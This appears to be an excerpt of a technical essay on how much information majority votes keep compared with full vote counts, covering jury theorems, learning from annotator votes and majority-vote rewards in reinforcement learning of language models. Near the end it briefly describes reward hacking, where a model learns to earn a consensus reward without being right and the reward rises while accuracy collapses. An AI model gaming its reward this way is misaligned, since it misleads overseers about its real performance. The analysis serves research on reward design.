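A small loss in bits can still matter to someone who cares about rare errors. With five votes at 90 percent accuracy, the label leaves 0.071 bits of uncertainty and the counts leave 0.043. The difference comes mostly from 3–2 votes, which occur 8 percent of the time and have the wrong leading answer one time in ten. After a unanimous vote, the leading answer is wrong about one time in 59,000.

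### When accuracy varies from question to question

So far we have assumed that every question is equally hard, which is our least realistic assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tension between Condorcet's two main assumptions, that jurors vote independently and that each is more often right than wrong. Jurors who see the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes, so their votes are independent only if we hold the evidence and other shared circumstances fixed. But some circumstances are misleading, and in those the jurors are no longer more often right than wrong. Repeated samples from a language model are likewise independent only for a fixed question, and the model's accuracy may be very different on the next one.

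Suppose, then, that a model is right 90 percent of the time on half of the questions and guesses on the other half, and that nobody knows which questions are which. There are again two equally likely answers and five votes. The results are as follows:

| Split | Probability of the split | Question is an easy one | Leading answer is right | Uncertainty left (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 0.3530 | 0.115 | 0.546 | 0.994 |
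| 4–1 | 0.3205 | 0.512 | 0.756 | 0.802 |
| 5–0 | 0.3265 | 0.904 | 0.952 | 0.277 |

The vote counts supply 0.301 bits of information about the correct answer. The majority label is right 74.6 percent of the time, so it supplies 0.182 bits, or 60 percent of the information in the counts. A single vote is right 70 percent of the time on average, but this rate varies by question. If it were 70 percent on every question, the label would keep 80 percent of the information in the counts.

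The label loses more here because the margin now also shows how hard the question is. After a unanimous vote, the question is 90 percent likely to be easy, and a unanimous majority on an easy question is almost never wrong. After a 3–2 vote, the model is 89 percent likely to have been guessing, in which case the leading answer is right only half the time. If we already knew whether each question was easy, the counts would supply 0.478 bits and the label 0.464, so the label would keep 97 percent. Nearly all of the loss in the second example therefore comes from not knowing how hard the question is.

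A label with three possible values instead of two can recover much of the loss. Suppose we report the majority answer after 5–0 and 4–1 votes but report 3–2 votes as too close to call. This summary supplies 0.260 bits, or 86 percent of what the counts supply. Even reporting an answer only when the vote is unanimous supplies 0.236 bits, which is more than the majority label does. In the first example, however, the unanimous-only summary supplies 0.042 bits, compared with the majority label's 0.098, because unanimous votes are rare there and the other votes are still informative.

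When accuracy varies between questions, the loss may remain however many votes are added. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if circumstances that favour the truth are at least as common as equally misleading ones, the accuracy of a majority vote in a very large group tends to the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side. Here the limit is 0.5 + 0.25, or 75 percent, and five votes almost reach it. The information in the label tends to 0.189 bits, while the information in the counts tends to 0.5 bits, because with enough votes the vote share shows whether a question is easy and, if it is, which answer is correct. With unlimited votes the label therefore keeps 38 percent of the information, a smaller share than with five.

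List's result fails in this setting too. The leading answer is right with probability 0.871 after a 3–0 vote but 0.756 after a 4–1 vote, although the margin is the same, because even one dissenting vote suggests that the question is hard. When the margin is one vote, the probability falls as the number of votes grows, from 0.70 after a single vote to 0.61 after a 2–1 vote and 0.55 after a 3–2 vote.

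Romeijn and Atkinson (2009) make a general form of this objection to List's result in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*. They compare a jury of ten that votes 10–0 with a jury of a hundred that votes 56–44. For any fixed accuracy, the second vote is stronger evidence because its margin is 12 rather than 10. But the same accuracy is unlikely to have produced both votes. By their calculation, the unanimous vote fits accuracies of about 0.79 or more, and the divided vote fits accuracies of about 0.61 or less.

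They therefore treat the accuracy as unknown, with every value between one half and 1 equally likely beforehand, and use the vote as evidence about it. The 10–0 verdict is then right with probability 0.9995 and the 56–44 verdict with probability 0.884. As the jury grows, this probability falls towards one half if the margin stays fixed, but rises towards 1 if the majority's share of the vote stays fixed above one half. The verdict with more votes is still always the more probable one.

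List had already identified one exception. If jurors are better at recognizing guilt than innocence, or the reverse, the size of the jury matters as well as the margin. List adds in *What is special about the proportion?* that the proportion can become significant if jurors' accuracy depends on the size of the jury. That may happen in real juries, but drawing more independent samples from a model does not change the accuracy of each one. Unknown difficulty is the more relevant exception for language models.

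The share that the label keeps can fall far below 2/π. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* (Häggström, Kalai and Mossel, 2004) gives an example in which all voters have the same accuracy, drawn at random between a small positive number and 1, and vote independently given that accuracy. If the small number is 0.1, a single vote is right 55 percent of the time, and a majority is right at most 55.6 percent of the time, however many people vote. The paper shows that the majority's choice is still the best possible guess, even for someone who sees every vote.

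The votes contain much more information than that guess uses. With a very large number of votes, the right answer always gets at least 10 percent of them, so an answer with more than 90 percent must be right. This happens on one question in nine. On the rest, the two answers are equally likely to be right, whatever the split. The counts supply one bit on a ninth of the questions and nothing on the others, or 0.111 bits on average. The majority label supplies 0.009 bits, about 8 percent of that, because it does not show whether the winning answer got more than 90 percent of the votes.

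## Does a learner do better with every vote or with the majority label?

So far the unknown has been the answer to a single question. Most labelled datasets are used to train a model that can handle examples nobody has labelled, so the unknown is a rule that covers all examples. Majority labels can lose much of the information about that rule even when nearly all of them are right. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2024) calculate this loss for a simple kind of classifier in *How many labelers do you have?*

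### One classifier fitted in two ways

Suppose there are n examples, and each of m annotators answers yes or no to every one. A list of numbers x, such as measurements taken from a photograph, describes each example. The model multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, written ⟨θ*, x⟩, where θ* is the list of true weights. The score determines the chance that an annotator says yes:

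P(yes) = 1/(1 + e^(−score)).

A score of 0 gives even odds, and a score of 2 gives 88 percent. The examples with a score of 0 form the boundary between yes and no. All annotators share the same weights and vote independently of one another on a given example.

The direction of the vector θ* fixes the boundary, and therefore which answer is more likely for each example. Its length fixes how quickly agreement among annotators rises with distance from the boundary. Cheng and colleagues therefore measure two errors. The classification error is the distance between the estimated vector and the true one after both are scaled to length 1. When this error is small, it nearly equals the angle between the vectors, and if the examples are spread evenly in all directions, the fraction the classifier gets wrong is that angle divided by π. The calibration error is the distance between the unscaled vectors,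 so it is small only if the model also gets the probabilities right.

They then compare two fits. Both use logistic regression, which picks the weights that make the observed labels most probable. One fit uses all nm votes. The other reduces the votes on each example to a majority label and treats that label as if it were a single vote. With normally distributed x, many examples and many votes, the results are as follows:

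| | All votes | Majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the estimated direction | proportional to 1/(nm) | proportional to 1/(n√m) |
| Length of the estimated weights | the true length | about 0.91√m times the true length |

Quadrupling the number of votes per example therefore cuts the variance to a quarter if the learner keeps all the votes, but only in half if it keeps only the majority labels. The paper does not give a value for the constant in the last row, but for normally distributed x its equations yield π/√12, or about 0.91.

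The last row shows that the majority-label fit is overconfident. With 25 votes per example, it inflates every score by a factor of about 4.5. If 60 percent of annotators would say yes to an example, the fitted chance of a yes is about 86 percent. That is far too high for a single annotator, but close to the 85 percent chance that a majority of 25 would say yes. The inflation is therefore an error only if the user wants to predict individual votes.

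A user who wants the annotators' own probabilities could divide the weights by 0.91√m, but only if they know m, the number of annotators, and how the annotators' agreement depends on the score. Cheng and colleagues prove that without this knowledge nobody can recover the length of the weight vector from majority labels. For any other length and any other number of annotators, some other curve relating scores to votes would produce the same majority labels with the same probabilities. Even someone who knows the curve and the number of annotators gets a less precise estimate of the length as m grows.

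### Why the loss grows with the number of votes

An example helps locate the boundary only if its label is uncertain. A single vote is uncertain for a wide range of examples, but a majority of m votes is nearly certain unless the example's score is within a few multiples of 1/√m of zero. For instance, when 60 percent of annotators favour yes, the majority of 101 votes is yes 98 percent of the time. If the examples are spread smoothly across the boundary, only about a 1/√m fraction of them are close enough to it to be informative.

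On the few examples near the boundary, each vote is close to a coin toss, and the majority label keeps a fixed share of the votes' information, up to the 2/π that holds for weak evidence. On the other examples it keeps almost none. Since only about 1/√m of the examples are near the boundary, the majority labels are worth roughly m × 1/√m = √m votes per example, out of the original m. A learner fitted to all the votes can also use the clear-cut examples. A 90–10 split and a 70–30 split give the same majority label, but they show how far each example lies from the boundary, which helps to determine the weights.

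This is the opposite of what happened with a single question, where the loss disappeared as the votes accumulated because the majority label became almost certainly right, leaving nothing more to learn about the answer. Here the learner is trying to locate the boundary, and a predictable label adds nothing to what it knows about that.

How fast the loss grows depends on how many examples are hard. Cheng and colleagues describe this with an exponent β. For small ε, the share of examples on which an annotator's chance of saying yes is within ε of one half is proportional to ε^β. The variance of the majority-label fit then changes with m like m^(β/2 − 1). Normally distributed x has β = 1, which gives the 1/√m in the table. If β is near 0, most examples are close to coin tosses, and majority labels do almost as well as the full votes. If β is 2, extra votes do not improve the rate, and above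 2 they make the fit worse. Hardly any examples then lie near the boundary, so many boundaries separate the majority labels perfectly, and logistic regression may not converge to any of them.

The paper proves that no estimator restricted to majority labels can improve on these rates, although a better one could improve the constants. The loss therefore comes from reducing the votes to majority labels, as the data processing inequality suggests.

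The rates also imply how to divide a fixed budget of B votes among examples. If the learner keeps every vote, the variance is proportional to 1/B however the votes are divided. If it keeps only majority labels, the variance is proportional to √m/B, where m is the number of votes per example, so it is best to collect one vote on each of as many examples as possible, provided that unlabelled examples cost nothing. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove a similar result for benchmarks that test which of two classifiers is more accurate. When labels are costly and may be wrong, such a benchmark should have one label per item rather than a majority of several.

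### When the model of the annotators is wrong

Everything so far assumes that the learner has the right curve. Suppose instead that annotators click at random a tenth of the time. Their chance of saying yes then levels off at 95 percent, however clear the example, while the logistic curve keeps rising towards 100. Cheng and colleagues show that the fit on all votes still finds the right direction eventually, but that its variance is now proportional to

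(1/n) × (E + V/m).

V comes from the randomness of the votes, and its contribution shrinks with more votes per example. E is the average squared gap between the fitted curve and the true one, and it doesn't depend on the number of votes. On each example, this gap shifts the estimated boundary slightly, in a direction that depends on the example's other features. These shifts cancel out over many examples, but extra votes on the same examples don't change them. The fit on all votes therefore stops improving beyond some number of votes.

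The majority-label fit uses the same wrong curve, but its variance keeps falling like 1/√m. Only examples near the boundary affect this fit, and any smooth curve through one half is approximately straight there. Farther from the boundary, where the logistic model is inaccurate, the majority label is nearly certain under both the true curve and the logistic one. With enough votes per example, the majority-label fit therefore becomes more accurate than the fit to every vote, even though it uses less information. Cheng and colleagues see this as a reason to clean data by voting when it is hard to model how the labels arose.

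However, the majority-label fit can need a very large number of votes to do better than the fit on all votes. Suppose the features are independent and normally distributed, the scores have a standard deviation of 2, and annotators click at random a tenth of the time. By the paper's formulas, with 50 votes per example the fit on all votes has less than a quarter of the variance of the majority-label fit. The majority-label fit overtakes it only at around 200,000 votes per example. That number would be lower if the curve fitted much worse, but a mild error in the model is not a reason to discard votes.

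The robustness also does not extend to errors that most people share, such as counting only the smallest squares in a grid. That is because, in every version of the model, each annotator is more likely than not to be right on every example that isn't exactly on the boundary.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *To Aggregate or Not?*, also find that neither approach is always better. For the several common training losses they analyze, separate labels are preferable when the labels are very noisy or there are few annotators. This need not conflict with Cheng and colleagues' finding that noise narrows the gap between the two fits, because their rates describe what happens as the number of votes per example grows. With only three unreliable votes, the majority is often wrong.

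### Why this does not contradict the inequality

The majority labels depend on θ* only through the votes, so they contain no more information about θ* than the votes do. By Blackwell's results, the best method for using the votes is at least as good as the best method for using the labels. But a particular method will not necessarily do better with more information. Logistic regression on all the votes is the best method in large samples if the logistic curve is correct, but otherwise it may not be.

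Cheng and colleagues describe a better method. It makes a rough estimate of the direction, uses the votes to learn how agreement depends on the score, and then refits the weights with the learned curve. If the estimate of the curve is consistent, the variance again falls like 1/m. The original fit failed to use this information in the votes because it had the wrong curve.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) uses the example of an encrypted text to show that processing can make information easier to use. The encrypted text and the plain text have the same mutual information with anything one might want to predict, because unlimited computation can turn one into the other, but a human reader can predict far more from the plain text. The paper therefore measures information relative to a limited set of prediction methods, and processing can increase information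 measured this way. Unlike decryption, voting permanently destroys some information, but it may leave the rest in a form that a simple method handles better.

### Experiments with human votes

Cheng and colleagues tested their predictions on human labels from two datasets. BlueBirds contains photographs of birds, and CIFAR-10H has about 50 people's labels for each of 10,000 small photographs in ten classes. They turned the ten classes into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the picture shows a cat, and represented each image with 40 numbers from a pretrained neural network. They then fitted both kinds of classifier using 1 to 45 votes per image and tested them on held-out images.

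On the full CIFAR-10H set, the fit on all votes and the fit on majority labels differed little, because more than 80 percent of the images had a unanimous vote. The test was therefore repeated on the 441 images where at most 90 percent of annotators agreed. On these images and on BlueBirds, both fits improved with more votes, and the fit on all votes improved more, in both classification error and calibration.

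The theory predicts a wider gap for easier problems when the number of votes is very large, so the result on the full set does not contradict it. If one person in a thousand mislabels an image, 50 votes will be unanimous 95 percent of the time, and a unanimous vote gives both fits the same labels.

A third experiment used simulated annotators on the 60,000 images of CIFAR-10. Cheng and colleagues drew the votes from a neural network's output probabilities, which they could sharpen or flatten to imitate experts or a careless crowd. They included Dawid-Skene and GLAD, two methods that estimate how reliable each annotator is. The fit on all votes had the lowest error. Hard labels from the two reliability methods did better than plain majority labels, and probabilities from the same methods did better still. The simulated annotators followed exactly the model the learner assumed, so this experiment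 could not have revealed the weakness of the fit on all votes.

Larger networks trained on human votes give similar results. Averaging the logistic loss over all the votes on an example is the same as training on their vote shares, which researchers call soft labels. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, trained an 18-layer image network from scratch on CIFAR-10H, with 10 runs per method:

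| Training labels | Accuracy | Calibration error | Loss on annotators' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 85.7% | 0.070 | 0.728 |
| Majority-free smoothing baseline (label smoothing) | 85.9% | 0.060 | 0.626 |
| Soft labels | 86.9% | 0.019 | 0.510 |

The baseline in the middle row spreads a little of each label's probability evenly over all the classes, regardless of how people voted on the image. It closes some of the gap in the last column, so part of the benefit of soft labels comes from softness alone. The rest depends on matching each image with its own votes. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh shuffled the vote distributions among the images, accuracy fell to 12 percent, close to guessing. Soft labels made from only five votes per image gave a loss of 0.586, well below the 0.728 for majority labels.

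Soft labels improve accuracy much less than calibration, and the accuracy gain is about as large as the variation between runs. Mixup, a standard technique that trains on blends of two images, reached 88.2 percent accuracy, higher than soft labels, but its calibration error was 0.098. Someone who cares only about accuracy may therefore have better options than collecting more votes.

The gain in accuracy can be larger when the images are ambiguous. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) collected new human labels for two sets of images. It measured the effect of replacing the original label with the new majority label, and separately the effect of replacing that majority label with the full distribution. On the more ambiguous set, using the full distribution instead of the majority label added 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points for every network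 tested. The test counted an answer as correct if it matched the new majority label, so the full distribution helped even with predicting the majority.

### Disagreement as the thing to learn

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* that when people legitimately disagree, the correct training target is the distribution of their answers, which a single label misrepresents. They compared soft labels, which keep that distribution, with majority labels on hard CIFAR-10H images, politeness ratings, and ChaosNLI, where 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another. With soft labels, accuracy was about the same on the images and politeness ratings, and rose from 51.8 to 55.3 percent on ChaosNLI. The divergence between the model's predictions and the annotators' distribution fell on all three. The paper reports an average reduction of 32 percent,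 but its table shows reductions of 32 percent for the images, 16 for politeness and 13 for ChaosNLI, which average about 20.

A model trained to match the annotators' distribution has an advantage on tests of that match. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) argues that such tests measure agreement with human uncertainty rather than the quality of decisions. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), by contrast, objects that most new methods for learning from disagreement are still judged against single labels, which hides what they are meant to improve.

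The appropriate test depends on whether the question has a right answer. If people differ over whether a request is polite, how they differ may be all there is to predict. The grid question has a right answer, and a model that learned to reproduce its 32 votes would answer 16 about a third of the time. Those votes are evidence about the answer rather than the target the model should learn to match. The same caution applies to rewards built from a model's own vote shares.

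## Does the published theorem on majority-vote rewards show what it is used to show?

Du and colleagues use the data processing inequality to argue against the majority reward. Their first theorem is that majority voting discards information about which rollouts are right, and their second is that it gives a biased estimate of the model's accuracy. The inequality in the first theorem is correct, but it holds for every possible reward, so it cannot count against this one in particular. The added claim that some information is always lost is false as stated. The proof of the second theorem is about a different quantity from the one in the theorem. Their underlying objection, that the minority votes are evidence too, is sound, but it needs a different inequality to support it.

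### What Theorem 2.1 compares

Take a single question whose right answer is fixed. Let P be the set of M rollouts that the model produces, and let Y be one of them, picked at random. R(Y) is the true reward of that rollout, 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. R_MV(Y;P) is its majority reward, based on the majority label of P. Theorem 2.1 is the inequality

I(R(Y); R_MV(Y;P)) ≤ I(R(Y); Y).

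Du and colleagues add that the inequality is strict whenever the model has some chance of being right and some chance of being wrong.

The proof starts from the fact that the true reward R(Y) is a function of the rollout Y. The majority reward R_MV depends on Y and on the other members of P. Once Y is known, the other members add no information about R(Y), so the three quantities form a chain R(Y) → Y → R_MV, and the data processing inequality applies. This step is valid even if the rollouts depend on one another, because Y determines R(Y).

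But for the same reason, the inequality is not very informative. Since Y determines R(Y), the right-hand side is H(R(Y)), the entropy of correctness, and no variable can have more mutual information with R(Y) than that. The bound therefore holds for the majority reward, for a frequency reward (which gives each rollout the vote share of its own answer), for a reward decided by a coin toss, and for an answer key, which satisfies it with equality. Because every reward satisfies the bound, it gives no reason to replace one reward with another.

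### Merging answers without losing information

The strictness claim would be more useful, but it is false. The proof is right that equality requires the majority reward to be a sufficient statistic for R(Y). The error is in the next step, which infers that a map from many possible outputs to 0 or 1 must discard information about the reward. The true reward is itself such a map, and it keeps all of that information. In the grid example it maps the answers 16, 29 and 25 all to 0, and the differences among them don't matter for judging whether a rollout is right.

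For an exact counterexample, suppose a model always produces three rollouts, two right and one wrong, in random order. A rollout picked at random is right with probability 2/3, so the model meets the theorem's condition for a strict loss. But the majority label is always right, so the majority reward always equals the true reward, and both sides of the inequality are 0.918 bits.

These rollouts are artificial. If the first one is right, the second is right with probability 1/2 instead of 2/3, and ordinary sampling from a language model does not create this dependence. With independent rollouts, the strictness claim holds for every finite M. There is some chance that all M rollouts give the same wrong answer and some chance that all M are right. Every rollout earns 1 in both cases, so a reward of 1 never makes it certain that an answer is right.

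The doubt can be very small, though. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model is right 90 percent of the time, so that correctness has an entropy of 0.469 bits. The majority reward carries 0.294 bits of that with three rollouts, 0.402 with five and 0.465 with eleven. Whenever the right answer is the model's most probable one, the majority label is almost certain to be right in a large sample. The majority reward then matches the true reward, and the gap shrinks to zero as the sample grows. The theorem gives no lower limit on the loss, so it can't show that the loss matters in practice.

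### Equal information in opposite directions

The figure for three rollouts is easy to check. A right rollout misses its reward only if both of the others are wrong, which happens 1 percent of the time. A wrong rollout earns a reward if at least one of the others is also wrong, which happens 19 percent of the time. For a model that is right only 10 percent of the time, the two chances trade places:

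| | Model right 90% of the time | Model right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right rollouts that earn 1 | 99% | 19% |
| Wrong rollouts that earn 1 | 19% | 99% |
| Share of rewards of 1 that go to right rollouts | 98% | 2% |
| Information about correctness | 0.294 bits | 0.294 bits |

Mutual information is the same in both columns, although the first reward would train the model to give correct answers and the second would train it to give wrong ones.

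Adding rollouts makes the two cases more extreme. Wang and colleagues, in their analysis of majority labels for TTRL, consider questions with two answers and a model whose accuracy differs from one half by at least γ. They show that the majority of m rollouts differs from the model's more probable answer with probability at most e^(−2mγ²). For 31 rollouts and an accuracy of either 0.9 or 0.1, this bound is less than one in 20,000. The rewards are then almost all correct at an accuracy of 0.9 and almost all inverted at 0.1. In both cases the mutual information is close to the full 0.469 bits, so the standard of Theorem 2.1 does not distinguish rewarding only wrong answers from rewarding only correct ones.

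### A measure with a sign

A learner needs right rollouts to earn more than wrong ones. The natural measure is therefore a difference:

J = P(reward is 1 | rollout is right) − P(reward is 1 | rollout is wrong).

Statisticians call it Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect answer key, 0 for a reward unrelated to correctness, and −1 for a perfectly inverted one. In the table above it is +0.80 for the first model and −0.80 for the second. Mutual information drops the sign. If a fraction a of the rollouts are right and a fraction b earn a reward, then for a weak relation

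I ≈ J² × a(1 − a) / [2 ln 2 × b(1 − b)],

and the square is the same for J and −J.

The sign of J matters because GRPO compares each rollout's reward with its group's mean. The average reward of right rollouts differs from that mean by (1 − a)J, and dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change the sign. So on average the update favours right rollouts when J is positive and works against them when J is negative.

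Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, build a theory of training under noisy rewards on this index. They treat each question as a choice among a few recurring lines of reasoning, some right and some wrong. In the simplest case, with one of each, let w be the probability of a wrong response, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Then w changes over time as

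dw/dt = −η (J/σ) w²(1 − w)².

If J is positive, w falls towards 0, and noise only slows the fall. A J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. If J is zero, w does not change systematically, and if J is negative, w rises towards 1. Rad and colleagues tested this by corrupting the rewards of a small Qwen model trained to write Python. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

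The same factor appears in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025), which also includes a penalty for moving far from the original model, as many training runs do. The penalty stops training before w reaches 0, and stops it earlier when the reward is noisy, so noise lowers the final accuracy as well as the speed of training. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) arrives at J from the problem of choosing a language model as a judge. When such a judge is used to estimate how often two other models show some behaviour, the estimated difference is J times the true difference, so a judge with a negative J would rank the two models in the wrong order.

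J alone does not predict how training will turn out. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty rewards. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72 percent on the MATH-500 benchmark after the experimenters flipped the rewards on 40 percent of the questions, compared with 76 percent without flips. That agrees with the theory, since J was still 0.2. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30 percent, where J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. The kind of error also matters. With J at 0.3 in both cases, a code-writing model scored 16.0 when most errors were missed rewards and 14.6 when most were undeserved rewards, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

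*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tests the theory in a preregistered experiment with naturally faulty rewards, which come from unit tests that let some incorrect programs pass. These unit tests still have a positive J. In line with the theory, the incorrect programs that passed did not become more common in any of the three families tested, but in two of them they did not become rarer either, at least during the experiment.

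### The sign for majority rewards

For the majority reward, J follows directly from the votes. If the label is right, every right rollout earns 1 and every wrong one earns 0, so J is 1. If the label is wrong, no right rollout earns anything, and the wrong ones that match the label all earn 1. With a majority share of s and a fraction a of right rollouts,

J = −s/(1 − a).

In the grid example, J is 1. If the top two counts are swapped, so that 16 has 14 votes and 30 has 11, J is −14/21, or −0.67. Within a single group of rollouts that contains both right and wrong answers, the majority reward is either perfect (J = 1) or favors wrong answers over right ones (J < 0).

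*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) measures the error as the fraction of rewards that are wrong, regardless of sign. The error is zero when the label is right. When the label is wrong, a fraction s of the rollouts get a reward they don't deserve and a fraction a miss one they do, so the error is s + a. The wrong label has at least as many votes as the right answer, so undeserved rewards are at least as common as missed ones. In a controlled experiment on arithmetic problems, Tan and colleagues held the total error fixed and varied the mix, and they too found undeserved rewards more harmful.

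J also helps to interpret the measurements of Zuo and colleagues on AIME 2024, where 92 percent of the rewards were right although only 37 percent of the labels were. A rule that rewards nothing would have come close to 92 percent, but its J is zero. If the reported accuracy, majority share and reward accuracy all describe the same rollouts, about 83 percent of the right rollouts and about 7 percent of the wrong ones earned a reward, so J over all the questions together was roughly 0.77.

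So J can be strongly positive overall even when it is negative on most questions. The model seldom gave the right answer on questions with wrong labels, so few correct rollouts went unrewarded. GRPO compares rollouts only within a question, so the overall J doesn't predict the effect of training. But it suggests that a count of wrong labels exaggerates the damage.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue more generally against analyzing one question at a time, because each update combines many questions and changes parameters that they all share. They find that at practical batch sizes, a question's own rollouts account for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that question. The model may therefore still improve on a question with a negative J if the rest of the batch has the opposite effect.

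They also show that J does not capture whether errors follow a pattern. If each reward flips independently with probability ε, the expected update is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, which equals J, so it shrinks but keeps its direction. In their measurements, random flips of up to 30 percent of the rewards left the direction unchanged. But when they flipped the same fraction by a rule common to all the questions, choosing the longest right responses and the shortest wrong ones, the update no longer pointed in the right direction. Errors that follow a pattern add up across questions instead of largely cancelling, as unrelated errors do.

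### The inequality that supports the objection

Theorem 2.1 takes the right answer, A, as given. Only someone who knows A can tell for certain from a rollout whether it is correct, and in TTRL nobody knows A. If A is uncertain, the theorem's inequality can fail.

Suppose a yes-or-no question is equally likely to have either answer, and each of three independent rollouts is right with probability 0.9. A rollout is right with probability 0.9 whether it answers yes or no, so its answer alone gives no information about whether it is right, and I(R(Y);Y) is zero. The majority reward still carries 0.294 bits about whether the rollout is right, because the reward also depends on the other two votes. Voting is useful only because agreement with other rollouts adds information to a single rollout.

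A bound that allows for this must have all the votes on its right-hand side. For the correctness of a rollout, the bound is I(R(Y); R_MV) ≤ I(R(Y); Y, N), where N is the vote counts. For the truth itself, it is the inequality for the chain A → N → L:

I(A;L) ≤ I(A;N).

This inequality does support Du and colleagues' claim about majority voting, because it compares the label with the votes that produced it. The label loses information whenever it is not a sufficient statistic, and the loss can be large, as in Häggström and colleagues' example.

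But the corrected inequality applies to evidence, and a reward also has to turn evidence into an update in the right direction. So the inequality does not show that DARE, the reward Du and colleagues build from the whole distribution of answers, trains a better model.

### Three averages in the theorem on bias

Theorem 2.2 assumes that the rollouts share a hidden influence, Z. They are independent given Z but positively correlated overall because Z varies. The theorem states that the average majority reward differs from the model's accuracy whenever Z affects the distribution of answers.

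The average majority reward is the average vote share of the leading answer, since that is the fraction of rollouts that earn 1. The proof replaces it with the probability that the majority label is right, and compares that with the accuracy of a single rollout. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* defines all three quantities separately, and they can be far apart:

| | Average majority reward | Label is right | Rollout is right |
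|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent rollouts, accuracy 0.9 | 91% | 97.2% | 90% |
| Three independent rollouts, accuracy 0.1 | 91% | 2.8% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, before training | 16.6% | 37% | 12.9% |
| Z makes accuracy 0.6 or 0.9, very many rollouts | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| Z makes accuracy 0.8 or 0.2, very many rollouts | 80% | 50% | 50% |

The last two rows assume two possible answers and two equally likely values of Z. In the fourth row, Z affects the answers but the average reward equals the accuracy, so the statement fails in the limit of many rollouts, which the proof uses. In the fifth row, the average reward is too high but the two quantities in the proof are equal, so the proof fails even though the statement holds.

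The proof also allows for an exception, when the majority label is always right. A single rollout is sometimes wrong in that case, as in the fourth row, so the difference in accuracy between the two is as large as it can be. That difference is the benefit of voting, and it would be odd to call it a bias.

The average majority reward overstates accuracy whenever a wrong answer can win the vote. The leading answer always has at least as many votes as the right one, and it has more whenever the right answer trails. This is true even with independent rollouts, as the first two rows show, so correlation is not the reason. For a fixed model and prompt, separate samples are independent anyway. Du and colleagues measure correlation by how much the text of the rollouts overlaps, but independent samples also overlap heavily if the model has only a few ways of answering.

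The overstatement is still a useful warning sign. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* treats a gap between the average majority reward and the average true reward as evidence of reward hacking, in which the model learns to earn the reward without being right. But a high average reward does no harm in itself, because GRPO subtracts the average from each reward.

Du and colleagues derive a further danger from Theorem 2.2, that early mistakes reinforce themselves. The danger is real, but it comes from the negative J on questions with wrong labels and does not require correlated rollouts. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how each update makes a popular wrong answer more popular, so that it wins the next vote by a larger margin. Gupta and Joshi cite a majority-vote run in which the accuracy of the rollouts fell from 44.0 to 2.4 percent while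 the training reward kept rising. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, often saw rewards of this type improve accuracy at first and then ruin it, as the model came to give the same final answer to every question in a batch.

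## What is the most that a consensus reward can convey about the right answer?

The inequality I(A;L) ≤ I(A;N) compares the label with the votes, but it puts no limit on the votes themselves. To find one, we have to extend the chain back to where the votes come from, and forward to the model that the reward trains:

right answer → model and question → rollouts → vote counts → majority label → reward → updated model.

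The right answer can influence a rollout only through the question, which may state or imply it, and through the model, which may have learned something relevant in earlier training. The only other influence on a rollout is the random number generator used to pick the tokens, which is independent of the right answer.

### What the votes add for someone who knows the model

Imagine an observer who knows exactly how likely the model is to give each answer to the grid question, but not which answer is right. The probability of drawing a vote of 14, 11, 5 and 2 from that model is the same whether the right answer is 30 or 16, so seeing the votes leaves the observer's odds unchanged. The label and the rewards depend only on the votes, so they leave the odds unchanged too. If R is any consensus reward, then

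I(A; R | model, question) = 0.

This holds for the majority reward, the frequency reward and any more elaborate consensus reward, however many rollouts are sampled. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in words. It notes that even with several refinements of majority voting, the reward still comes from the model's own answers, with "no independent guarantee of correctness".

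This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which five votes at 60 percent accuracy supplied 0.1345 bits. The observer in that example knew that the model favours the right answer by 60 to 40, but not which answer it favours. Votes are evidence about the right answer only because they help show which answer the model favours. An observer who already knew that would have had the full bit before seeing any votes.

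A verifier is outside this chain, because its reward depends on A directly. If the observer thinks 30 and 16 are equally likely and the verifier accepts a rollout that answers 30, the observer learns the right answer and gains one bit, the most that any two-valued reward can supply on average. With four equally likely answers, learning whether 30 is right supplies 0.811 bits on average, and with a thousand it supplies only 0.011. Checking a second rollout with the same answer adds nothing, and the total for one question never exceeds H(A).

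A reward's entropy does not show whether the reward contains new information about the right answer. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) calculates that a two-valued reward has an entropy of 1 bit per rollout when half of the rollouts pass, 0.81 bits when two of eight pass and 0.54 bits when one of eight passes. A majority reward that half of the rollouts earn also has an entropy of 1 bit, but someone who knows the model learns nothing new about the right answer from it.

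### A ceiling that more samples cannot raise

Let q be the model's answer distribution, meaning the probability with which it gives each answer to the question. The votes are draws from q, so A → q → N is a chain, and

I(A;N) ≤ I(A;q).

As the number of rollouts grows, the vote shares converge to q and the information in the counts rises towards I(A;q), which it can't exceed.

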